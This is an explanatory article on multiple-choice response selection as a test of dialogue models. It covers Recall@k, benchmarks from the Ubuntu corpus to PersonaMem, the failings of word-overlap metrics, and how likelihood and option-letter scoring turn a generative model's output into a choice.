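# Multiple-choice response selection as a test of dialogue models, and how it compares with free generation

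## What is response selection, and how is it scored?

Response selection is a test for conversational AI in which a model reads a conversation that stops just before someone replies, then picks the right reply from a list. Researchers took up the format in the mid-2010s for chatbots that could only repeat stored sentences. They now use it to test large language models, the general-purpose text generators behind today's AI assistants. The main alternative is free generation, in which the model writes its own reply and a person or another model grades it.

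The conversation is the *context*, and each possible reply on the list is a *candidate*. The candidate counted as correct is the *gold reply*, which in the older datasets is what the person in the original conversation said next. The rest are *distractors*. Older papers, such as Lowe, Serban and colleagues' *On the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems with Next Utterance Classification* (2016), call the task next utterance classification.

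### One item

Suppose Maya messages a friend that the airline has cancelled her flight and the next one leaves at six in the morning. The friend asks where she will sleep. Maya answers that every hotel near the airport is full. The context ends there, and the candidates are these:

- A: "I'd soak them overnight, otherwise they never go soft."
- B: "Come to mine, I'm twenty minutes away and the sofa folds out."
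- C: "Oh no, that's awful."
- D: "The second season is much better than the first."

B is the gold reply because the friend sent it. The tester took the other three from unrelated conversations. A and D are easy to rule out, but C would also have been a normal reply, and a model that picks it gets no credit. A distractor that would make a good reply is called an *acceptable distractor*. Random sampling will inevitably include some, since people write "oh no" in many conversations. Deriu, Rodrigo and colleagues (2019) call this a major drawback of the approach in their *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems*.

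Many models score every candidate on how well it fits the context, then rank the candidates by score. If the gold reply, B, gets 0.81, C gets 0.74 and the other two get close to zero, the gold reply ranks first. If C had scored 0.85, the gold reply would have ranked second, which is a miss if only the top choice counts and a success if the tester accepts the top two.

### Recall@k and the chance level

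Recall@k is the share of test items in which the gold reply is among the model's k highest-ranked candidates:

Recall@k = (items with the gold reply in the top k) / (all items)

The term "recall" comes from information retrieval, where it means the share of relevant documents that a search finds. Each item here has only one gold reply, so its recall is either 1 or 0. Recall@1 is the same as accuracy, and some papers call it hits@1.

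Take five items with four candidates each, and say the model ranks the gold reply 1st, 3rd, 1st, 2nd and 4th.

| k | Gold reply in the top k | Recall@k | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 5 items | 40% | 25% |
| 2 | 3 of 5 items | 60% | 50% |
| 3 | 4 of 5 items | 80% | 75% |
| 4 | 5 of 5 items | 100% | 100% |

The chance level is the score a model would get by ranking the candidates at random. With N candidates, the gold reply is equally likely to land in any of the N places, so the chance of it being in the top k is k/N. Recall@k can only rise as k grows, but so does the chance level, and at k = N every model scores 100%. In this batch, the lead over chance shrinks from 15 points to 10, then 5, then 0 as k grows. Five items are also far too few to show that a model beats chance, since a random guesser would get two or more of them right about 37% of the time.

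A Recall@k figure therefore means little without N. The notation hits@1/20 supplies it: accuracy on lists of 20 candidates, where guessing earns 5%.

### Chatbots that pick and chatbots that write

Response selection is easiest to understand through retrieval chatbots, the systems that researchers first scored with it. A retrieval chatbot chooses from a store of replies instead of writing its own. When a message arrives, the program compares the conversation with the stored replies and sends the best match. Serban, Lowe and colleagues (2015) explain in *A Survey of Available Corpora for Building Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that these systems usually turn the context and every stored reply into points in the same mathematical space, then look for the reply closest to where a good answer should be.

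One such system comes from Lowe, Pow and colleagues (2015), in *The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus*. A neural network reads the context word by word and condenses it into a list of numbers, c. It does the same for a candidate, giving r. The estimated probability that r really follows c is

p = σ(cᵀMr + b)

where M is a table of weights and b a single number, both of which the network learns in training, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training consists of showing the network true pairs of context and reply alongside false pairs with a random reply, and adjusting the weights until p comes out high for the true ones.

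A generative chatbot, by contrast, uses the context to assign a probability to every word that could come next, picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats. It can produce sentences that nobody has written before, but Deriu and colleagues note that early neural versions tended to give generic answers, in the worst case the same answer whatever the user had typed.

Some systems combine generation and selection by producing a handful of replies and then choosing among them. Deriu and colleagues also describe selection modules that only pick the best output from several different chatbots.

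For a retrieval chatbot, the test is a smaller version of its normal task, with ten or twenty stored replies to rank instead of a few million. Lowe and colleagues point out that a developer can turn a model trained on the task into a working chatbot by letting it search the whole corpus. The replies will be fluent because people wrote them, and the developer can remove offensive ones beforehand. Lowe and colleagues also argue that selection and generation would become the same task if the distractors included every possible reply, which is true as a limit, though no test comes close to it.

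Testers can score a generative model on response selection by ranking the candidates by the probability the model assigns to each, as Serban and colleagues suggested in 2015, even though the model doesn't choose from a list when it talks to a user. Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) did this in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents* with Persona-Chat, a collection of small talk between paid participants who each played a character described in a few sentences. On lists of 20 candidates, with the character descriptions hidden from the models, their best ranking model had a hits@1 of 0.349. Their generative model scored 0.092, not far above the 0.05 expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues thought the direction of the gap was "perhaps obvious", since ranking models are trained to do what hits@1 measures, but they were struck by its size.

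### From 2005 to 2026

Recall was used to evaluate dialogue before models were asked to choose from a list of candidate responses. Lowe and colleagues trace its use in dialogue to *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2005), in which Schatzmann, Georgila and Young tested simulated users, programs that play the customer to help train a travel-booking system. They gave each simulator a turn from a real booking call and compared its response with what the real caller had done. Recall was the share of the caller's actions that the simulator predicted, and precision was the share of its predictions that were right. If the caller said "no" and gave a departure city, and the simulator gave only a departure city, recall was 50% and precision was 100%. The best of the three simulators reached a recall of about 33% on calls outside its training data.

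The Ubuntu Dialogue Corpus introduced the list of candidate responses ten years later. Its dialogues come from public chat rooms where people help each other with the Ubuntu operating system. Many conversations happen in a room at once, so Lowe and colleagues separated out two-person dialogues by looking at whom users named in their replies. This produced about 930,000 dialogues and 7.1 million messages, with an average of just under eight turns per dialogue.

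The test uses a held-out 2% of the dialogues, cut off at varying points and stored as triples of context, response and flag. The flag is 1 if the response is the actual next message and 0 if it is a distractor, a message picked at random from elsewhere in the test set. No one has to label the responses, since the correct ones come from the chat log. In one example, a user asks about moving some drives and is told that it won't work that way. The correct reply suggests buying an enclosure and copying the files over USB, while the distractor explains how to list and kill running processes.

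The corpus paper also shows that longer lists are harder. The best network picked the gold reply 87.8% of the time with one distractor and 60.4% of the time with nine. With nine distractors, the gold reply was in the network's top two 74.5% of the time and in its top five 92.6% of the time. A method that only compares words, giving more weight to rare ones, picked the gold reply from the lists of ten 41.0% of the time, slightly ahead of a simpler neural network at 40.3%.

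In 2016, Lowe and colleagues tested both people and a model on the task, using five candidate responses. Persona-Chat used twenty in 2018, and the ConvAI2 competition later built on its data.

The Dialog System Technology Challenge, a recurring research contest, then used much longer lists of candidates. Its sixth edition had used ten candidates. The seventh, which Yoshino, Hori and colleagues (2019) describe in *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7*, used 100 and, in one subtask, 120,000. On Ubuntu conversations, the best system had a Recall@1 of 0.645 with 100 candidates and 0.067 with 120,000, where a random guess would be right about once in 120,000 tries. The organisers also tried lists with several correct replies, and lists that in a fifth of cases had no correct reply, so the system had to be able to reject every candidate. The top Recall@1 on that last variant was 0.511.

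With lists this long, Yoshino and colleagues also reported Recall@10, Recall@50 and mean reciprocal rank, which scores an item 1 if the gold reply ranks first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The five invented items above would average 0.62.

Most distractors in earlier dialogue benchmarks were random utterances. Reading tests for machines were already using purpose-written wrong answers. For MCTest (2013), which Deriu and colleagues mention, people were paid to write children's stories with four-option questions, including the wrong answers. Recent dialogue benchmarks are closer to this. In PersonaMem, introduced in *Know Me, Respond to Me* (Jiang, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote the long chat histories and the candidate replies, and the distractors are sensible replies that rest on outdated or irrelevant facts about the user. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues,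 2025) requires all four options to be reasonable, with only one suited to the particular user.

Researchers were still using both versions of PersonaMem in 2026 to test systems that help a language model remember its user. *Learning What to Share and What to Personalize* uses the first version, and *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* uses the 5,000 questions of the second.

| Test | Candidates | Chance level | Distractors | Best Recall@1 in the paper |
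|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ubuntu corpus, 2015 | 2 | 50% | Random | 87.8% |
| Ubuntu corpus, 2015 | 10 | 10% | Random | 60.4% |
| Persona-Chat, 2018, no character description | 20 | 5% | Random | 34.9% |
| Seventh challenge, 2019, Ubuntu data | 100 | 1% | Random | 64.5% |
| Seventh challenge, 2019, Ubuntu data | 120,000 | 0.0008% | Random | 6.7% |
| PersonaMem, 2025 | 4 | 25% | Written | about 52% |

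The systems being tested changed along with the distractors. PersonaMem tested general language models such as GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5, which generate text and had no special training in ranking replies. In its main test, the models choose one option by its letter. This produces no ranking, so Recall@2 and similar metrics can't be calculated, and accuracy is the only score.

The meaning of the gold reply also changed. In the Ubuntu corpus, it is the message somebody actually typed next. In PersonaMem, it is a reply built to match a user profile that was also built for the benchmark, so the scores are only as valid as that construction. The 52% in the last row and the 60.4% near the top are not directly comparable, because the Ubuntu network had to find the actual next message among nine random ones, most of them presumably off topic, while the language models had to choose between four sensible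 replies using what they knew of the user.

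## Why score choices instead of written replies?

Most chatbots now write their own replies, which are hard to mark because one context has many good replies. Researchers call this the one-to-many problem. Maya's friend offered her the sofa, but another friend might have offered to drive her home, asked whether the airline would pay for a room, or suggested a hostel, and none of those would be wrong. *Natural Language Generation* (2025), an overview of automatic text writing, describes the problem as more pronounced in open-ended conversation than in translation. Two good replies can mean quite different things, whereas two translations of a sentence should share its meaning even if their words differ.

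*Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References* (Gupta, Mehri and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an emergency call. The caller reports a break-in, and the recorded reply is "When was this break-in?" The dispatcher could just as well have asked if anyone was hurt, or promised to send someone right away.

### Counting shared words

In the mid-2010s, researchers often marked written replies automatically by counting the words they shared with the reply on file. One simple measure is word-overlap F1. Precision is the share of the model's words that appear in the gold reply, and recall is the share of the gold reply's words that appear in the model's (this is a different recall from Recall@k). F1 combines them:

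F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the gold reply to Maya is "Come to mine, I'm twenty minutes away and the sofa folds out." One chatbot answers "You can stay at my place tonight", which makes the same offer but shares no words with the gold reply, so its F1 is 0. Another answers "The sofa is twenty minutes away and I'm out." This doesn't help Maya, but eight of its nine words appear among the gold reply's twelve, so its F1 is 0.76.

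BLEU, a measure from machine translation, also counts runs of words. In its usual form it is

BLEU-N = b × (P₁ × P₂ × … × P_N)^(1/N)

where Pₙ is the share of runs of n words that match and b is a penalty for replies that are too short. BLEU-2 therefore looks at single words and pairs, and BLEU-4 at runs of up to four. Because the formula multiplies the shares, a single run length without a match takes the whole score to zero, unless the tester adds a small constant to prevent it. METEOR, also from translation, gives credit for synonyms and paraphrases. ROUGE-L comes from summarisation and looks for the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order.

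Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, compared these measures with human ratings. They took 20 contexts from Twitter and 20 from the Ubuntu corpus, with five replies to each: a random message, two replies picked by retrieval models, one written by a generative model, and one written by a person. Twenty-five volunteers from their computer science department rated how well each reply suited its context, from 1 to 5. After excluding two volunteers who agreed too little with the rest, the researchers calculated the Spearman correlation between each measure's ranking of the replies and the human ranking. A correlation of 1 means the order is the same, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

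| Measure | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Half of the raters against the other half | 0.95 | 0.96 |

None of the Ubuntu correlations was statistically significant, and even the Twitter result for BLEU looks fragile. Almost no replies shared four consecutive words with the gold reply, so the BLEU-4 figure is mostly BLEU-2 plus some noise. When Liu and colleagues removed punctuation and very common words, the correlation for BLEU-2 fell from 0.36 to 0.20, which suggests that much of it came from words like "the" and "i".

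They also tried measures that compare the meanings of words, using lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. These reached about 0.2 on Twitter but nothing significant on Ubuntu. In one exchange, someone wrote that they had never felt sadder, and the proposed reply included "just so happy for you". The measures gave this reply a high score, probably because the numbers for "happy" are close to those for "welcome", a word in the gold reply.

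The study used only 100 replies per corpus, so each correlation could be off by about 0.2 in either direction, and there may still be a weak correlation on Ubuntu. Deriu and colleagues later summarised the finding as no correlation for word overlap, which is fair for Ubuntu but too strong for Twitter.

The ConvAI2 competition also showed that a meaningless reply can score well on an automatic measure. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that 23 teams entered chatbots trained on Persona-Chat, with F1 as one of three automatic measures. During the competition, the organisers discovered that a program could beat every entrant on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like", a string they had made from several frequent words in the training data. It scored 19.6 out of 100 on the test set, against 19.5 for the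 best entrant, and 20.5 against 19.1 on the validation set.

In a sample conversation from the dataset, one person asks how old the other's children are, and the reply is "I have four that range in age from 10 to 21. You?" The fixed string shares "i", "to" and "you" with that reply, for an F1 of about 29. A chatbot that answered "Teenagers mostly, plus one adult" would get zero. A string of common words shares a few words with nearly any reply, while a specific answer scores well only if the person used similar words. The fixed string beat the best entrant on the test set by only a tenth of a point, but a meaningless sentence shouldn't come anywhere near the top on a measure of conversation.

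*Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue* (2026) describes the word-overlap metrics BLEU, ROUGE and F1 as still widely used to evaluate dialogue, and again finds that their scores diverge from ratings by people and by language models.

### More references, or more graders

One remedy is to collect more good replies. Gupta and colleagues paid crowdworkers to write four more for each of 6,740 contexts from DailyDialog, a set of everyday conversations. They then scored a model's reply against whichever of the five references it matched best. On 500 replies that people had also rated, the correlation with those ratings rose from 0.03 to 0.21 for BLEU-2 and from 0.11 to 0.22 for METEOR, and every other measure they tried also improved. But even with nearly 27,000 extra replies, the highest correlation was only 0.28. Five references still leave out many good replies.

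The other remedy is to have people grade everything, which is slow and expensive. ConvAI2's organisers could afford 100 paid conversations for each finalist, so they first used automatic measures to cut the field to seven. They also let unpaid volunteers chat with the finalists and score them. One volunteer typed little except "Bye" and gave the chatbot 5 out of 5. So many of the volunteers' conversations were senseless or offensive that the organisers discarded the results.

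### The case for selection

When Lowe and colleagues introduced the Ubuntu corpus in 2015, they gave two reasons for not scoring written replies yet. Models probably couldn't write good replies at the time, and the researchers preferred a task on which the field could make progress. They also had no sound way to score the replies, since word-overlap metrics would give low scores to reasonable ones and human scoring was "highly impractical". They proposed response selection as a useful metric "for the time being".

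A list of candidates avoids the one-to-many problem by leaving out most of the good replies, so testers don't have to consider them. Sato, Akama and colleagues (2020) count this as a main advantage in *Evaluating Dialogue Generation Systems via Response Selection*. A model that would have asked the caller whether anyone was hurt can still choose "When was this break-in?" over a line about tennis. The method only works if none of the distractors is also an acceptable reply.

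Lowe and colleagues described further advantages in 2016. A program can mark the answers simply by checking whether the model picked the gold reply. Testers can make the task harder by adding candidates, as the Ubuntu results showed, or by choosing distractors that resemble the gold reply. The score is also easy to interpret, whereas a BLEU score of 0.04 means little without other BLEU scores on the same data.

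Individual mistakes can also be informative. In one of Sato and colleagues' items, a mother tells her son to stop playing computer games. The correct reply is "Mom, I'll be finished soon," and a distractor is "You are to be finished very soon." A model that picks the distractor may have failed to track who is supposed to finish.

People can take the same test, so testers can compare a model's score with a human one. Selection is also easier than generation, because the model has to recognise a good reply instead of writing one.

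That last advantage is also a reason for caution, since recognising a good reply and writing one may be different skills. Lowe and colleagues acknowledged in the 2015 paper that doing well at selection is "not a gauge of good performance on next utterance generation". They hypothesised that improvements in selection would eventually lead to improvements in generation, but didn't test this.

Sato and colleagues instead assume that a system able to write good replies can also select them. If so, a low selection score suggests that a model writes poorly, but a high score proves little, because a model might learn to choose replies without learning to write them. This assumption is enough for their purpose, which was to pick promising systems from a large field before people graded them. Treating a selection leaderboard as a ranking of how well models write requires the stronger claim from 2015.

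Language models now write fluently, so the difficulty of generation is no longer a reason to avoid testing it. The remaining arguments for multiple choice are cost and consistency. *PRISMM-Bench* (2025), a benchmark about inconsistencies in scientific papers, uses multiple choice partly because language models that grade free text (judge models) gave different scores to identical answers and tended to favour models from their own family. Jiang and colleagues also avoided judge models in PersonaMem.

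*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) argues that multiple choice stayed popular because there was no scalable alternative, and that it can now be replaced by having language models check whether a free answer matches a reference. The argument is more convincing for questions with a definite answer than for conversation, where a good reply may not match the single reference (the one-to-many problem).

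The original format is still in use. Cuayáhuitl and Jang (2026), in *A Dataset of Robot-Patient and Doctor-Patient Medical Dialogues*, recorded medical students consulting with volunteers who played patients. They name writing and choosing the next reply as two ways to study it, but their benchmark uses only choosing. Each item has the doctor's actual next sentence and 19 random sentences from the dataset's other doctor turns, so random guessing would score 5%. The benchmark clearly separated three models from 2024 and 2025 without needing a doctor to grade the answers. On 1,062 items, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%, DeepSeek V3 63% and GPT-5 mini 49%. These scores don't measure which model would ask a patient the best questions if it had to think of them itself.

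### People take the test

For the first year or so, nobody checked how well people do at response selection. If the random distractors were often good replies, even careful readers would miss the gold one. If people scored no higher than the models, the test could not measure further improvement.

Lowe and colleagues ran the check in 2016 with 145 paid participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and eight volunteers from their university's computer science department, whom they called lab experts. The questions came from film subtitles, Twitter and the Ubuntu corpus. Each had a context of up to six turns, one correct reply and four distractors drawn at random from the same corpus, so random guessing would score 20%. Participants answered 30 or 40 questions in at most 40 minutes. The researchers also tested the neural network from the Ubuntu paper on the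 same task with all three corpora.

| Recall@1 | Films | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid participants, little or no Ubuntu knowledge (135) | 65.9% | 74.1% | 52.9% |
| Paid participants, self-described Ubuntu experts (10) | in the row above | in the row above | 52.0% |
| Lab experts (8) | 69.7% | 88.4% | 83.8% |
| Neural network | 50.6% | 66.9% | 66.2% |

Every group did far better than chance, so the task is feasible. Scores in the Ubuntu column also differ by expertise, with the lab experts 31 points above the paid non-experts. The margins of error are about 8 points for the lab experts and 3 for the non-experts, so the gap is too large to be noise. Most of the paid participants had never used Ubuntu, and they had to tell one technical message from four others full of the same jargon.

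Effort, rather than knowledge, may explain some of the gap. The lab experts took about 50% longer, and they also did better on Twitter, where no special knowledge should be necessary. But their lead there was 14 points, less than half of their lead on Ubuntu, so knowing the subject probably helped. The ten paid participants who described themselves as experts did no better than the rest. Lowe and colleagues took this as a sign that paid participants don't rate their own expertise accurately, though ten people is a small sample.

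The paper's abstract describes the network's performance as similar to that of the human novices. That holds for the average across the three corpora, where the network scored 61% and the novices 64%, but the network was 13 points ahead on Ubuntu and 15 points behind on films. It scored below the lab experts on all three, which left room for better models.

The lab experts missed almost a third of the film items. Lowe and colleagues suggest this is because lines from films are often short and generic, and subtitles leave out what the viewer can see. The experts may also have picked some distractors that were acceptable replies, a possibility that Deriu and colleagues point out the study didn't examine. They also cite DeVault and colleagues (2011), who found that human judges choosing replies for a simulated witness in military training agreed on the same reply only about half the time. On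 Twitter, acceptable distractors can explain misses on at most 12% of the items, since the lab experts got 88% right.

Newer benchmarks don't always allow such a clean comparison between people. In *DialToM* (Yadav, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026), crowdworkers inferred a speaker's state of mind from a conversation. A harder task was to choose how a conversation would continue, given only a description of the speaker's state of mind. A professional expert answered 20 items of this task and got them all right, while most of the 14 language models scored near or below the 25% chance level. The crowdworkers never tried the harder task, so the results don't show what expertise adds.

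Lowe and colleagues concluded that response selection was useful but "by no means sufficient", and recommended using it alongside as many other relevant measures as possible. Their study couldn't have shown more than that, because no one in it wrote or rated a reply. All five researchers had also worked on the study that tested BLEU against human ratings. That study found that word overlap matched the ratings poorly, but it left out Recall@k because Recall@k applies to retrieval. So selection was proposed as the replacement for word overlap without yet having been compared with human ratings.

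## How does a model that writes text make a choice?

A retrieval chatbot is built to choose replies, but a generative model only assigns probabilities to possible next words. To test it on a list of candidates, the tester has to add a rule that turns those probabilities, or the text the model writes, into a choice. Testers use several rules, and the same model can pick different replies depending on the rule.

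### Comparing lists of numbers

The simplest case is the dual encoder that Lowe and colleagues trained on the Ubuntu corpus, because it only scores pairs. Each pair's score is σ(cᵀMr + b), where c represents the context and r represents the candidate. Since σ always increases with its input and b is the same for every candidate, neither affects the ranking, so the candidate with the highest cᵀMr ranks first.

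Lowe and colleagues describe Mr as a context generated from the reply, which the network then compares with the real one. Suppose c and Mr each have only two numbers, and c is (2, 1) for Maya's conversation. If Mr is (1.5, 0.5) for the sofa offer, the score is 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 0.5 = 3.5. If Mr is (−1, 0.5) for the message about soaking beans, the score is −1.5. With b at zero, σ turns these scores into probabilities of 0.97 and 0.18.

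The network encodes each candidate separately, so a system can encode them all in advance. *Real-time short-response selection for spoken dialogue systems* (Ohnaka, Onishi and Yoshino, 2026) uses this to fill the pause before a voice assistant's main answer with a short reply such as "I see". The paper's system took less than a tenth of a millisecond on a laptop to choose among 10,000 stored replies. A small language model that chose by generating a reply's number took 0.7 seconds with 100 candidates and almost a minute with 1,000.

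The dual encoder was also more accurate. It picked a reply with the right wording in 15.7% of 14,446 test cases, against 7.6% for the language model and 6.4% for random choice. But it had trained on nearly 100,000 replies from the same collection of Japanese conversations, and it worked from the audio. The language model had only a transcript and two examples, so the gap may be due more to training than to the scoring rule.

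### Writing first and matching afterwards

An encoder can also help a generative model choose. The model writes its own reply, g, without seeing the candidates. The encoder then turns g and each candidate r into lists of numbers, e(g) and e(r), and the tester picks the candidate with the highest cosine similarity:

cos(e(g), e(r)) = e(g)·e(r) / (|e(g)| × |e(r)|)

This is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

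*A retrieval-based dialogue system utilizing utterance and context embeddings* (Bartl and Spanakis, 2017) did this with ten candidates from Ubuntu conversations. Its generative model reached a Recall@1 of 34.8%, compared with 10% for random guessing. A system that used the same encodings but took its replies from similar past conversations reached 44.1%. In one example, a user asked where to find the log after a crash, and the person who answered pointed to the folder /var/log. The retrieval system replied "somewhere in /var/log", while the generative model named an unrelated file.

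This is the only rule here that scores a reply the model has written, and it brings back the one-to-many problem. A model might ask Maya whether the airline will pay for a room. That is a good reply, but its list of numbers may be closer to the list for "Oh no, that's awful" than to the list for the sofa offer, in which case the model would get no credit.

### Adding up probabilities

Likelihood scoring uses the probabilities that a generative model already produces. From here on, c and r stand for the texts themselves. The model handles text in *tokens*, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the context and the tokens before it. Testers add logarithms instead of multiplying, because the product quickly becomes tiny:

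log p(r|c) = log p(x₁|c) + log p(x₂|c, x₁) + … + log p(x_T|c, x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Here x₁ to x_T are the reply's T tokens. The logarithm of a probability is never above zero, so an extra token can only leave the sum unchanged or lower it. This puts long replies at a disadvantage. A common remedy is to rank the candidates by log p(r|c) / T, the average per token.

Take two short replies to Maya, with invented scores, and count each word, comma and contraction ending as a token.

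| Reply | Tokens | Summed log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Oh no, awful" | 4 | −8 | −2.0 |
| B: "Come to mine, I've got a sofa bed" | 10 | −12 | −1.2 |

Choosing by the sum gives A, since −8 is higher than −12. This means the model assigns A about 55 times the probability it assigns B as the exact next reply. Choosing by the average gives B, whose tokens have a typical probability of 30%, compared with 14% for A.

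The average also has a weakness, because adding predictable words raises it. If A continued with four more tokens at −0.2 each, its sum would fall to −8.8 but its average would rise to −1.1, enough to beat B. A stock phrase at the end of a reply can raise the average without making the reply any better.

### Discounting replies that fit anywhere

Both versions can favour common replies. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a network on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles and gave it the line "what is your name". "I don't know" had a higher average log-probability (−0.91) than "My name is Robert" (−1.55). They attribute this partly to how common such replies are. "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the sentences in their subtitle data.

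Their correction subtracts the probability that the reply has without any context:

score = log p(r|c) − λ log p(r)

The tester chooses λ, which sets how heavily the score penalises common replies. At λ = 0 there is no penalty, and at λ = 1 the score measures how much more likely the reply is with the context than without it. The table uses the two averages from the study, but the values for replies without the context are invented.

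| Reply | With the question | Without context (invented) | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | −0.91 | −1.00 | 0.09 |
| "My name is Robert" | −1.55 | −2.80 | 1.25 |

The question hardly changes the probability of "I don't know", so that reply loses nearly all of its score. "My name is Robert" becomes much more likely after the question, and with these numbers it ranks first once λ exceeds about 0.36.

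Bayes' theorem gives another way to see why this works:

log p(r|c) − log p(r) = log p(c|r) − log p(c)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the full correction ranks replies by how well they predict the context. The question is easy to guess from "My name is Robert" but hard to guess from "I don't know", which could follow thousands of questions.

Estimating p(r) is difficult because a model rarely sees a reply with nothing before it. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) found in *Surface Form Competition* that these estimates varied wildly. They replaced the empty context with a short neutral opening, such as "because" when the options were possible causes.

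They also found that the most probable option may not be the best one, because different wordings of the same answer compete for probability. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and the only sensible option is "whirlpool bath". Much of the model's probability goes to "bathtub", which isn't on the list. In another, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, correctly gives "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gives "Canada" the higher probability when the first option is written "U.S. of A." The sofa offer to Maya also has dozens of possible wordings, and the test includes only one.

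Holtzman and colleagues tested the rules on several multiple-choice benchmarks. The correction did best on most of them. The table gives the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model on three benchmarks with four options per question.

| Benchmark | Sum | Average | Corrected for common answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
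| OpenBookQA (applying science facts) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

Each of the three rules gives the highest score once, and on HellaSwag the choice of rule changes the score by 24 points. A tester who tried all three and reported the highest score would make the model look better without changing it, so testers should choose the rule before the test.

### Naming a letter

In option-letter scoring, the tester puts the context and all the candidates in the prompt, labels the candidates A to D, and asks the model to name one. The tester can then read the probability of each letter as the next token and pick the most probable, or let the model write an answer and search it for a letter. The second method also works with commercial models whose full probabilities aren't available. The model can compare the candidates with one another, which it can't do when it scores them one at a time.

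Reading the probabilities is quick, but it can go wrong. Testers often rescale them so that the letters add up to 100%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) gives this calculation, which for option A is

share of A = p(A) / (p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D))

Suppose a model gives 2% to A, 1% to B and 0.5% each to C and D as the first token of its answer. The other 96% goes to other words, such as "I" at the start of "I think". Rescaling the four options to total 100% gives A a share of 50%, although the model would rarely begin its answer with A. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* points out that the first token's probability also doesn't measure the final answer of a model that reasons before it answers.

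*Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of error. In the first, the model begins with a sentence such as "I believe the answer is A", and a tester who checks only the first token misses the letter. In the second, the first token is a valid letter but doesn't refer to that option, so an answer that begins "A good reply would be B" would count as a choice of A.

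*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where scoring only the listed options failed badly. Each prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked the model, Qwen3-4B, to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. On 118 of 120 prompts, the model was about to answer the quoted question with a letter instead of giving a forecast. The scorer still produced a forecast because it compared only the probabilities of the five numbers, which in one example added up to about five in a trillion.

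Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts were no better than chance at telling which questions a reader would get right. Their AUC, the probability of ranking a correct case above an incorrect one, was 0.49, compared with 0.50 for guessing. When the researchers began the model's answer with "Out of 100 such readers, about", the AUC rose to 0.62. They recommend checking how much probability the permitted options receive before rescaling, and treat less than half as a warning sign. This check seems especially useful for dialogue, since a conversation that ends on a question may lead the model to answer the question instead of naming a letter.

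It is less clear how often this matters in ordinary tests. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark of moral reasoning about fables, found no significant difference between scoring the letter that Llama 3.3 or GPT-4o generated and scoring the most probable letter. But the comparison used only 100 items, and it couldn't detect a mismatch with a longer written answer because both methods used the first token.

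### The order of the options

Letter scoring also makes the order of the candidates matter. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured this on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. They ran the test four times, putting every correct answer at A, then at B, then at C, then at D. A model unaffected by the order would score the same each time. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst position, in percentage points.

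| Model | Answering at once | After "Let's think step by step" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 2.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

Putting five solved examples in the prompt made the smallest model's gap much wider, at 56.9 points. Larger models were generally less biased, and models that reason at length before answering showed almost no bias. The bias was often stronger in other languages. GPT-5.2's gap was 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

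*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, describes a disagreement among researchers about whether models favour a particular letter or a particular place in the list. The MMLU experiment can't settle this, because A always came first and D always last. A bias towards places can occur without letters. The language model that Ohnaka and colleagues tested chose by candidate number and still favoured replies near the start of the list.

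Shuffling the options helps, but it doesn't remove the bias from each answer. Suppose a model picks the gold reply on 40% of items, wherever it appears, and answers A on the rest. It would score 100% if the gold reply were always at A, and 40% if it were always at B. With random positions, it would score 40% plus a quarter of the remaining 60%, or 55%. The score would return to 40% if the tester asked each item in four orders, with the gold reply in each position once, and gave credit only when all four answers were right. *GYROval* describes reordering the options as the only workable remedy when the tester can see only a commercial model's text.

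### Letters against likelihoods

*Models Know Models Best* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared letter scoring with length-averaged likelihood on 22 models and eight benchmarks, and found that neither was better overall.

| Benchmark | Letter | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 77.8% | 41.5% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 63.6% | 40.1% |
| PIQA (everyday physical tasks) | 60.3% | 78.0% |
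| HellaSwag (continuing a description) | 34.4% | 70.8% |

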